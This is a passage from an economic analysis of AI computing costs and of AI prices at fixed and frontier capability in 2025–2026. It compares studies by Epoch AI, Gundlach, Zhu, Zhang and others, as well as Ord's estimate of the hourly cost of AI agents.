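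In the same month, the average price customers paid per token fell 39%, partly because usage grew for cheap models. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, also points to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that the industry's costs and income are moving further apart. However, the two price trends can coexist without growing losses. The hardware cost of a token is

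rent per hour / tokens generated per hour.

If rent rises by 38% while smaller models and better software triple the number of tokens a chip generates, the hardware cost per token still falls by 54%.

### Demand, memory and buildings

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in rents mainly to demand. Programmers began using AI agents that work for long periods and consume far more tokens than a chatbot conversation, and image and video generators increased demand further. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about three months later. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI tools could be worth five to ten times what they cost, which would make users slow to cut back when computing became more expensive.

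Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM, the memory used in computers and phones. It accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The servers that house AI chips also need ordinary DRAM, and by early 2026 contract prices for two common types were about four and five times what they had been a year earlier. Server manufacturers then raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. SemiAnalysis reports that some operators delayed or abandoned new installations as a result, which left fewer chips to rent.

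TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports research company Counterpoint's estimate that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%. This implies that the average price rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. DRAM prices had previously fallen 36% a year, and at that rate the increase cancels more than three years of declines.

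TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in 2025, so it misses most of the rise in memory prices. TrendForce expects the next type of high-bandwidth memory to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, 288 gigabytes of memory for one chip would cost about $7,000 to $13,000, up to half the 2025 price of an entire H100.

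Chips also need data centres to run in. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* points out that getting permits for a data centre, building it and connecting it to the grid can take years, so extra money can't quickly end a shortage. SemiAnalysis found that prices had jumped for data-centre space and for the gas turbines that power some data centres. Phillips also cites rising borrowing costs and growing political resistance to construction. These obstacles affect rents more than chip prices, because a renter can't use a chip without power, however little its owner paid for it. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, so even a 23% fall in server prices would lower the total by only about 14%.

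### A shortage or a broken trend

Shipments of AI hardware kept growing while a scarce input held prices above the trend, as happened in solar during the silicon shortage of the mid-2000s. A shortage widens the gap between prices and production costs until new factories open. If the cost of producing each unit of computation has itself stopped falling, new factories won't bring back the old decline.

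Memory appears to be in short supply. DRAM manufacturers shipped only slightly more than a year earlier, and their production costs are very unlikely to have risen 4.5-fold, so most of the increase must be profit. Manufacturers are also limiting deliveries. Industry sources expect supply from the leading companies to shrink by 30% to 50% over two to three quarters, according to *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026).

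Blackwell chips are cheaper per operation to buy than the older H100 but no cheaper to rent, which suggests that owners are keeping the saving while chips are scarce. Epoch AI's figures show that a buyer gets about 75% more performance per dollar from a Blackwell GB200 than from an H100. The Blackwell B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so SemiAnalysis's December rent of $6.62 an hour for a B200 is equivalent to about $2.90 for an H100, slightly more than the H100's transaction price of $2.74 in October. The comparison is rough because the rents come from different indexes and the calculation leaves out the value of the B200's larger, faster memory.

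Pressure on chip prices showed some signs of easing in late 2026. SpaceX cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 and Anthropic returned some chips, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Brokers told The Information that some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare capacity (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). New US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres also freed some chips, although Ornn recorded only a one-off dip in on-demand prices. Memory prices may take longer to ease. TrendForce expects DRAM price rises to slow to between 0% and 5% a quarter by late 2027, which would leave prices high instead of returning them to the old curve.

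Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, will be a better test of the hardware trend than rental prices. Nvidia has begun shipping the chips, but they had not appeared in its reported sales by July 2026. If Rubin offers much more computation per dollar than Blackwell despite expensive memory, the trend has continued through the memory shortage. If it offers little more even after memory prices fall, the trend has probably slowed.

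## The price of a fixed level of AI performance

AI customers pay for answers, and the amount of computation behind each answer has changed a lot, so chip prices alone can't show how fast AI is getting cheaper. Many researchers instead track the fixed-capability price, the lowest price of a given level of AI performance on a given date. Their estimates, and those of economists who build AI price indexes, range from a fall of about 40% a year to a 900-fold fall. Most of the gap comes from what each study counts and which models it follows.

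### From a test score to a price curve

The calculation starts with a benchmark and a target score. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines the measure for a single system as the least spending that reaches the target. A system that never reaches it has no price. For a whole market, the researcher takes the lowest of these figures among the models on sale at date t and calls it P(t). Repeating the search at later dates gives a series of prices, and a straight line fitted to their logarithms gives the rate:

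ln P(t) = a − μt

The price then falls by a factor of e^μ each year.

In March 2025 Epoch AI measured how the price of a fixed level of performance had changed on six benchmarks, using the price per million tokens. One target was GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model in early 2023. The table lists each model that reached that score at a new low price.

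| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

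The price fell about 310-fold in the 21 months between the first and last records, or 27-fold a year. The fitted line gives 40-fold a year, the figure Epoch AI published. The two rates differ because the price dropped 46-fold in eleven weeks in early 2024 and then hardly moved for seven months. A line fitted through a sudden drop in the middle of a record is steeper than one drawn between its ends.

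The target score is only a minimum, so the series doesn't reflect how far a model exceeds it. Phi 4, for example, scored 53%, far above GPT-4's 33%. A target of 33% is also easy to reach on an exam with four options per question, where random guessing would score about 25%.

Across all six benchmarks, Epoch AI's estimates of the price decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell most slowly, from $3.25 to 12 cents in 18 months. The price of matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond fell fastest. That estimate is based on four prices from 2024: $7.50 in May, $6.00 in June, $2.19 in September and 12 cents in December. The price fell about 60-fold in those seven months, and the 900-fold rate is an extrapolation of that decline to a full year.

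Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, set the 12-cent price. Replacing it with the next models to reach the score at a new low price and refitting the line cuts the rate of price decline from 900-fold to about 150-fold a year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines it found all came from the most recent year and might not last.

### Price per token and price per task

Epoch AI's 2025 series treats a token from one model as equivalent to a token from another. What a customer pays for a task is

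cost of a task = price per token × number of tokens used.

If a new model costs a third as much per token but generates five times as many tokens, the same task costs two-thirds more. Reasoning models made this a practical problem because they generate extra tokens.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming, and compared the actual costs with the list prices. In 21.8% of the pairings, the model with the lower list price cost more to use, by a factor of up to 28. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's, but its total cost was 22% higher, which implies that it used roughly five and a half times as many tokens. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models, which are often the cheapest per token, also tend to use more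 tokens than closed models on similar tasks. A series based on price per token therefore understates the relative cost of using open-weight models.

A price-per-token series can also mislead in the opposite direction, by rising while the cost of a fixed level of performance falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, needed about 5 million. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6 but cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much.

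A threefold fall in price over eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall over a year. Epoch AI put the general trend at "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold a year, but said its own 2025 figures were poor evidence on this point because they did not account for reasoning models.

### The cost of running a whole test

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running an entire benchmark. They took token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and records their prices, and always used the cheapest provider. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover GPQA Diamond, practice papers for the AIME (an American school mathematics competition) and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models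 to fix. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

Instead of choosing one target score, they fitted an equation to all the scores at once:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ · t

Here s is the model's score and t is time in years. Points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, so the middle term gives a rise from 90% to 95% almost four times the weight of a rise from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost for models with the same score.

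The study's main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, because a buyer who cares about cost would ignore the rest. For these models, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond and AIME fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, or 80% to 90%. The average decline on SWE-bench Verified was similar, but with much wider margins of error. With every model included, the declines were nearly half as large. The study also finds that the most capable models have become more expensive to run, even though the cost of any fixed score keeps falling.

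Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are so far below Epoch AI's highest figures from 2025. They count all the tokens a model uses, which raises the measured cost of reasoning models. They begin in April 2024, when good price data became available, so they miss the first years of the market, when prices may have dropped unusually fast. They also have almost ten times as many models per benchmark, so a single cheap model is less likely to determine the slope the way Phi 4 did.

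Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, also counts the full cost of reaching a score but starts in 2023. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. This rate is only slightly above Gundlach and colleagues' range, so the later starting date probably explains much less of the gap than the other two reasons do.

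### Newly reached scores get cheaper fastest

The 13-fold rate is an average over scores first reached at different times. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, the cost of a score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, when a model first reaches it. Two years later, the cost is falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

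Their best-known example comes from the steep part of this path. At the start of 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. This 725-fold drop equals about 80-fold a year, close to the rate for newly reached scores and six times the average rate.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided models into bands by GPQA Diamond score. Costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The choice of target can therefore explain much of the disagreement between studies. The measured fall will be much faster if a study tracks a score from when the best model first reaches it than if it starts with a score already common on the market.

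The slowdown also affects the comparison with solar modules. On a logarithmic chart, the cost of a fixed level of AI performance flattens over time instead of following the straight line of an exponential decline. The average rate of decline stays high because companies keep reaching new performance levels, and the cost of each new level falls steeply at first.

Roodman and Bye say that AI's cost has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing. That ratio fits the full sequencing record, in which costs fell by an average of 44% a year. But from 2007 to 2011 sequencing costs fell by 82% a year, and AI's cost has halved only about one and a half times as fast as sequencing costs did in that period.

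### Cheap, middle and flagship models

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by price instead of performance. A flagship model costs more than $5 per million input tokens, a middle model $0.50 to $5, and an economy model less than $0.50. Du compiled 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and fitted an exponential curve to each group.

| Group | Halving time | Yearly fall | Share of price variation the curve explains |
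|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Middle | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

These rates are far slower than the fixed-capability rates because Du groups models by price. A model whose price falls below $5 no longer counts as a flagship, so a curve fitted within one group misses any price fall that crosses into another. Du's headline comparison, for example, is a 600-fold fall from the flagship group to the economy group, from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model, in 2025.

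The fitted curves also match the data poorly. The flagship curve explains almost none of the variation in flagship prices, and Du concludes that these prices do not follow an exponential path. The boundaries between the groups are loose too. Du's example of a price path for the middle group starts with GPT-4 at $30, but the definitions class GPT-4 as a flagship. The results support only the modest conclusion that the prices companies charge for their best models have not fallen steadily, while cheap models have become cheaper.

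### Why an old model's price barely falls

A statistics office tracking the price of AI would probably start with its usual tool, a matched-model index, rather than with benchmarks. This index compares each product with itself across two successive periods, using only products on sale in both. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in its consumer price index. The alternative is a hedonic price index, which uses regression to hold quality constant across different products.

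The most detailed comparison of the two is *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). To study how fast AI models lose commercial value, Zhang, Zhang and Xu needed both prices and sales. They reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter, which resells access to models from nearly all major developers, using 437 archived copies of its pages and its more recent data feed. Their linked record covers 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, when OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion to 164 trillion tokens a week.

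Their hedonic index comes from a regression of each version's log list price on its capability, speed and context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), on whether it is a reasoning model, and on whether its weights are open. Versions that customers use more count for more. The regression also estimates an effect for each week, and the change in these weekly effects is the price change for a model of unchanged quality. The three measures of price gave very different results:

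- The hedonic index fell by 71% a year, halving in just under seven months.
- The average price that customers paid per token fell by 17% a year.
- The matched-model index fell by 14% a year when every version counted equally.

All three can be right at once. Suppose a market has two models at the start of a year. Model A performs well and costs $8 per million tokens, while model B is basic and costs $1.50. During the year both developers cut their prices by 14%. A third company then launches model C, which performs as well as A but costs $2.32, and all the customers move to it.

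| Model | Performance | Price at start | Share of tokens at start | Price at end | Share of tokens at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | $8.00 | 20% | $6.88 | 0% |
| B | Basic | $1.50 | 80% | $1.29 | 0% |
| C | High | – | – | $2.32 | 100% |

A matched-model index compares A's price at the start with A's price at the end, and does the same for B. Both prices fell by 14%, so the index also falls by 14%. C doesn't affect the index because it had no price at the start. The average price paid fell by 17%, from $2.80 (0.2 × $8 + 0.8 × $1.50) to $2.32. The price of high performance fell by 71%, from $8 to $2.32.

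The average falls so little because most customers used model C to get better answers instead of a lower bill. The users of B now pay 82 cents more per million tokens than before and get the performance that used to cost $8. Real customers switch more gradually, but Zhang and colleagues found the same mechanism. New versions offer more capability per dollar, and the old ones keep roughly the same price while their customers leave.

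In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of customer spending on OpenRouter. Anthropic launched a successor in late February, and within four weeks the old version had lost three-quarters of its share, even though its price never changed. Across the marketplace, list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a version was on sale. A typical leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period.

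When Zhang and colleagues weighted the matched-model index by tokens, it rose by about 11% a year. Google raised the initial promotional price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek did the same for DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026. Both versions were heavily used, so these increases outweighed many small price cuts elsewhere. A matched-model index for AI can therefore misstate the direction of a price change as well as its size.

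OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models by changing one line of text, and half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies is programming. Its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the AI companies' own chatbots. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, and think the two missing groups probably differ from them in opposite ways. AI companies usually switch their own chatbots to a new model as soon as they release it, while large companies that have built a model into their systems and tested it there switch more slowly.

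### A lower estimate from list prices

Zhu built a similar index from list prices alone and found a much slower decline. The index covers January 2025 to July 2026 and combines 21,024 prices from 86 providers with a capability scale that Zhu estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. In the main estimate, it fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The matched-model index fell by 7%.

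Zhu's method makes it possible to see where the decline came from. In a regression of this kind, the change in the index from one month to the next is

change in average log price − β × change in average capability

where β is the extra log price that buyers pay for one more unit of capability. Over a year the first part was +0.07, because the average model on sale became slightly more expensive. The second was −0.58, because the average model became much more capable. The total is −0.51, and e^(−0.51) = 0.60, a fall of 40%. Rising capability accounts for the entire decline, and it came in steps. February and September 2025 contributed half of the total, mainly through the arrival of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall at all.

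Weighting probably explains part of the difference between 40% and 71%. Zhu counts every listing equally, including models that hardly anyone uses, while Zhang and colleagues weight by tokens. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu found that weighting by tokens increased the estimated annual fall from 86% to 95%. The periods also differ, since Zhang and colleagues' record includes most of 2024.

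Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, a method much closer to Epoch AI's. Above the median level of January 2025, the lowest price fell by only 37% a year, or about 1.6-fold. This is close to the 1.7-fold decline in Gundlach and colleagues' lowest band, and in both cases the level was already common when measurement began. For models in the top quarter of that month, the lowest price fell by 57% a year.

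| Study | Period | What it measures | Times cheaper per year | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | 2021–2025 | Lowest price per token for a score | 9 to 900 | 89% to 99.9% |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023–2026 | Lowest cost per question for a score | 13 | 92% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Lowest cost of running a benchmark | 5 to 10 | 80% to 90% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2024–2026 | Hedonic price per token, weighted by use | 3.4 | 71% |
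| Zhu | 2025–2026 | Hedonic price per token, unweighted | 1.7 | 40% |

All the central estimates are well above the long-run rate of decline for solar modules, about 11% a year, but the lower end of Zhu's interval is not. Both hedonic indexes also measure the price per token, so they would overstate the fall in the cost of a task if newer models use more tokens. Zhu tried to build an index per completed task but could not establish a decline. The token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months, and the data included only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs. The result therefore does not test Roodman's 13-fold estimate.

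### The price falls of 2026

The average price of a token fell by about half during 2026, according to two indexes reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). Silicon Data's index, which weights prices by volume, fell 54%, from a peak of $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 by late October. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, tracks what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Its index fell 48%, from a peak of $1.22 in late February to about 63 cents.

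Both falls start from a peak, which makes them look steeper than the trend. Zhang and colleagues' average price paid, which covers most of the same months, fell by only 17% a year over its whole record. But average token prices fell again in November, so the decline continued past October.

Phillips attributes the fall to price cuts at OpenAI and Anthropic and to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, says each new generation of models from the big companies has been more capable and cheaper. Some of the cuts therefore came through new models, as in the three-model example. Switching to other companies' open-weight models can't directly lower Ramp's index, because it covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. The index's 48% fall must come from lower prices at those two companies, customers choosing the companies' cheaper models, or a change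 in the kinds of token customers buy.

That last change can be large. An AI agent rereads much of the same text at each step of a task. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, says providers store, or cache, this text and charge much less for reading it again. Suppose new text costs $1 per million tokens and cached text costs 10 cents. If the cached share of a customer's tokens rises from 20% to 80%, the average price falls 66%, from 82 cents to 28 cents, although neither price has changed. The customer's bill for a finished task may still go up, because the agent reads so much more text.

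Neither index holds quality constant, so neither measures the price of a fixed level of capability. They do suggest that customers in 2026 took more of the improvement as savings than those in the three-model example did. Ramp found that in August and September businesses used more tokens but spent no more on them, the first time its economists had seen this. Zhu's index of list prices did not fall in the first seven months of the year. List prices leave out discounts, caching and the choice of model, the factors most likely to have moved Ramp's figure.

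### Benchmarks that flatter cheap models

The price of a fixed level of performance is reliable only if the test used to measure that performance is reliable. The text used to train a model can include benchmark questions or similar material, and a model trained on it scores higher than its general ability warrants. If that model is also cheap, the price series shows the price falling earlier than it really did.

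Small errors in timing can greatly change the measured rate of price decline. Suppose the price of an ability really falls 100-fold in 18 months, or about 22-fold a year. If a cheap model reaches the target score six months early because the questions are familiar, the fall appears to take 12 months, and the measured rate is 100-fold a year. Epoch AI has said that its 2025 series is probably "unusually vulnerable" to this problem.

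Zhu tested directly for leaked questions. The capability scale depends on ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. For nine of these, Zhu could check whether models that were equally capable overall but released in different years scored differently. Six of the nine showed such differences. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

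Removing the six suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it greatly reduced the estimated price decline. The estimate that takes each capability score at face value fell from 59% a year to 32%. The main estimate fell from 40% to 29%, with an interval wide enough to include no decline. The rate can change this much while the ranking barely moves because the index depends on the distances between models. In Zhu's formula, removing the benchmarks barely altered the gain in average capability, but on the face-value estimate it halved β, the price of each unit of capability.

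Cheap models may also perform worse outside tests than their scores suggest. Developers often make them by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. In its February 2026 article, Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar work and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Part of the measured fall in cost may therefore be an artefact of using benchmarks to measure capability. Epoch AI also expects that models below some size can't have strong general abilities, however well developers train them, which would limit how far distillation can cut costs.

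A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that their series leaves out much of the cost of real work, including failed attempts, checking and human approval. In Roodman and Bye's example, the AI's cost per answer falls from 30 cents to $0.0004. If an employee also spends $5 worth of time checking each answer, the total falls from $5.30 to $5.00, or by about 6%. The percentage saving is much larger when nobody needs to check the answer or software can check it.

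### List prices and the cost of supply

All these studies measure the prices customers pay or companies list, which can differ from the cost of running a model. Another of Roodman and Bye's readers pointed out that investors have allowed AI companies to make large losses, so they may have subsidized part of the price decline. None of the price series can rule this out. If the companies later need to cover their costs, prices could rise without any change in the technology, as they did when Google and DeepSeek ended their promotional rates.

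Margins can also be very high. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a rival, R1, for 55 cents. Du argues that the premium for reasoning must have reflected market power, because no company could profitably sell at 55 cents if reasoning were expensive to provide. Du assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit, which the price alone can't establish. Still, when a competitor forces a company to give up a large margin, the price falls much faster than the cost, though this can happen only once.

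Discounts also make the prices customers pay differ from list prices. Large customers negotiate private contracts, and providers charge less for cached text and for work that can wait. The prices customers paid fell faster than list prices if these discounts grew, and more slowly if they shrank. Zhu found no public record showing which happened.

Open-weight models offer a partial check on whether falling prices reflect falling costs, because competition between hosts should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Gundlach and colleagues found that within bands of similar performance, prices fell only slightly faster across all models than across open-weight models alone. The main exception was the band from 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, where the price of closed models dropped suddenly and the price of open-weight models did not. Narrower margins or subsidies on closed models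 can therefore explain some of the decline, but most of it also appears among open-weight models, whose sellers have little margin to cut.

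## The cost of using the most capable AI

A falling price for a fixed level of performance is of limited help to a customer who always wants the best model. That customer pays the frontier cost, which is the cost of using the most capable AI available at a given date and which buys better performance over time. A lawyer who was content with GPT-4's answers in 2023 can now get equally good ones for a tiny fraction of the price, but a colleague who switches to every new flagship model may pay more each year.

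### Why new records can cost more

Suppose the cost of any fixed score falls by a factor of d each year. Suppose also that, at one date's prices, setting this year's record takes r times as much spending as matching last year's. The frontier cost then changes each year by a factor of

r / d.

Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the cost of inference falls tenfold, but a 1% better result takes 100 times as much inference. The best result then costs ten times as much as before. If it took only 5 times as much inference, it would cost half as much as before. We therefore can't tell whether the newest scores are getting more expensive just from how fast old scores get cheaper.

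To measure the frontier cost, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the price of running the record-holding model at each date on each of their three benchmarks. That price rose roughly 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold. Multiplying the two ranges gives an r between 15 and 180.

These figures come from very few models. Seven held the record on GPQA Diamond between April 2024 and November 2025, and five on each of the other two tests. Reasoning models, which use more tokens, arrived during those months, so part of the measured rise may be a one-time increase from the switch to reasoning.

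Costs near the top of the market can also fall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* describes Fable 5, from Anthropic's most capable line, as an upper limit on what businesses will spend, because most did not find the extra performance worth the price.

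### How much of the progress came from spending more

If record scores cost more to produce, some of the apparent progress in AI may come from larger budgets instead of better technology. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by fitting the trend in scores twice, once with time alone and once with the cost of the run included:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α + β₁ · t + β₂ · ln(cost).

On GPQA Diamond, β₁ was 1.30 a year without the cost term and 0.68 with it. At the first rate, the successor to a model scoring 50% would score 79% a year later. At the second, which holds spending constant, it would score 66%. About half of the measured progress is therefore associated with higher spending.

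That result is for models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and many of them are cheap. For the seven record holders alone, β₁ was 1.00 with or without the cost term. Seven models are too few to show that spending made no difference, but they don't support the idea that spending produced half of the progress in record scores.

Spending also mattered less on the other two benchmarks. Accounting for cost lowered the yearly trend by about 15% on AIME mathematics problems and 19% on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, where the margins of error are wide. On AIME, models costing 10 cents to run took about three months to match those costing a dollar. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming gained more from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model during training for successful answers. This training can improve a model without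 directly raising the cost of running it.

### Training costs are paid once

The cost of a record-setting model includes training it as well as running it. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated training costs from energy, staff and hardware, counting only the part of the chips' working life that each training run used up. For the models trained with the most computation, they found that the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. At that pace, they wrote in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), training the largest models would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

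The latest estimate is higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and training computation 5-fold a year since 2020. These rates imply that computation per dollar has risen by about 43% a year, which is within the range of estimates for hardware price-performance.

A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which also uses Epoch AI's data, suggests slower growth. *The price of the frontier* finds that the record cost of a training run rose roughly tenfold after inflation between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold each year. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have produced a rise of about 65-fold. Epoch AI doesn't explain how it calculated its rate, and a chart of records depends heavily on where it starts and on which companies' costs outsiders can estimate. A doubling each year is the safer figure for the most expensive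 runs since GPT-4.

A customer doesn't pay for training directly. If training costs F, the model gives N answers over its commercial life and each answer costs v to run, the average cost of an answer is

F / N + v.

Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and one cent per answer to run. If it gives ten billion answers, training adds five cents to each, for a total of six cents. If it gives a trillion, training adds only a twentieth of a cent. A popular model can thus be cheap to use however much it cost to train, but each answer still costs one cent for inference.

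A solar manufacturer also has to recover the cost of research and factories, but a factory can make modules for years. An AI company may have only months before customers move to newer models, so N has to grow large very quickly.

Training can cost more than inference. Using figures from The Information, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, with revenue of about $4.5 billion. That revenue covered inference, but not inference and training together. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, growing about as fast as training costs.

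Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It spent nearly $10 billion on computing for all purposes that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that this spending has been growing fourfold a year.

### Ord's hourly cost of an agent

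Benchmark questions usually have short answers, whereas companies increasingly use agents for work that would take a person hours. METR measures how well models handle longer tasks using a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Task length is based on how long skilled people take to do the same tasks, which are mostly in software. Claude Opus 4.1 had a time horizon of about two hours.

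Time horizons have grown exponentially for about seven years. The philosopher Toby Ord examined the cost of reaching them in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He notes that over the same period, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. If costs rise faster than horizons, the best agents become less competitive with human workers even as they become more capable. Ord compares such agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but are not practical.

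His measure is an hourly cost,

h = C / H,

where C is the cost of attempting a task at the model's horizon and H is the time a person would need for it. An agent that spends $20 on a two-hour task costs $10 an hour, whether it finishes in five minutes or all day.

METR could not give Ord a figure for C because it runs each model until performance has clearly stopped improving, and sometimes long after that, so its total spending can be many times what the result required. Ord instead used a METR chart from the release of GPT-5, which plots each model's horizon against the amount spent per task, with both axes logarithmic. Rearranging the formula gives ln H = ln C − ln h, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.

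For each model, Ord drew the cheapest such line that touched its curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Up to that point, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, so the hourly cost falls. Beyond it, the gain is less than 10% and the hourly cost rises. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

| | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost near the limit |
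|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 | $350 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 | $13 |

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks of two hours. That is roughly $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, or about 25 times as much for 2.7 times the work. GPT-5 failed half the time at both lengths.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use to lag further and further behind METR's trend.

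Ord acknowledges the weaknesses of his analysis. The chart covers few models, and he compared costs with horizons by eye, without calculating a trend or plotting costs against release dates. The definition of saturation is partly arbitrary. Some curves jump at the end because the model did not submit its answer until the last moment. Most seriously, METR had only estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models, using the price of the older and expensive o1. Ord thinks their true costs could be several times lower, and these are the models whose costs come closest to human wages.

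### What successful runs cost

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's public records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each successful run, it divided the token cost by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. It then took the median for tasks close to each model's horizon (0.79 to 1.29 times its length). Recent frontier models cost about 3% as much as human labour, and the ratio showed no upward trend across successive models.

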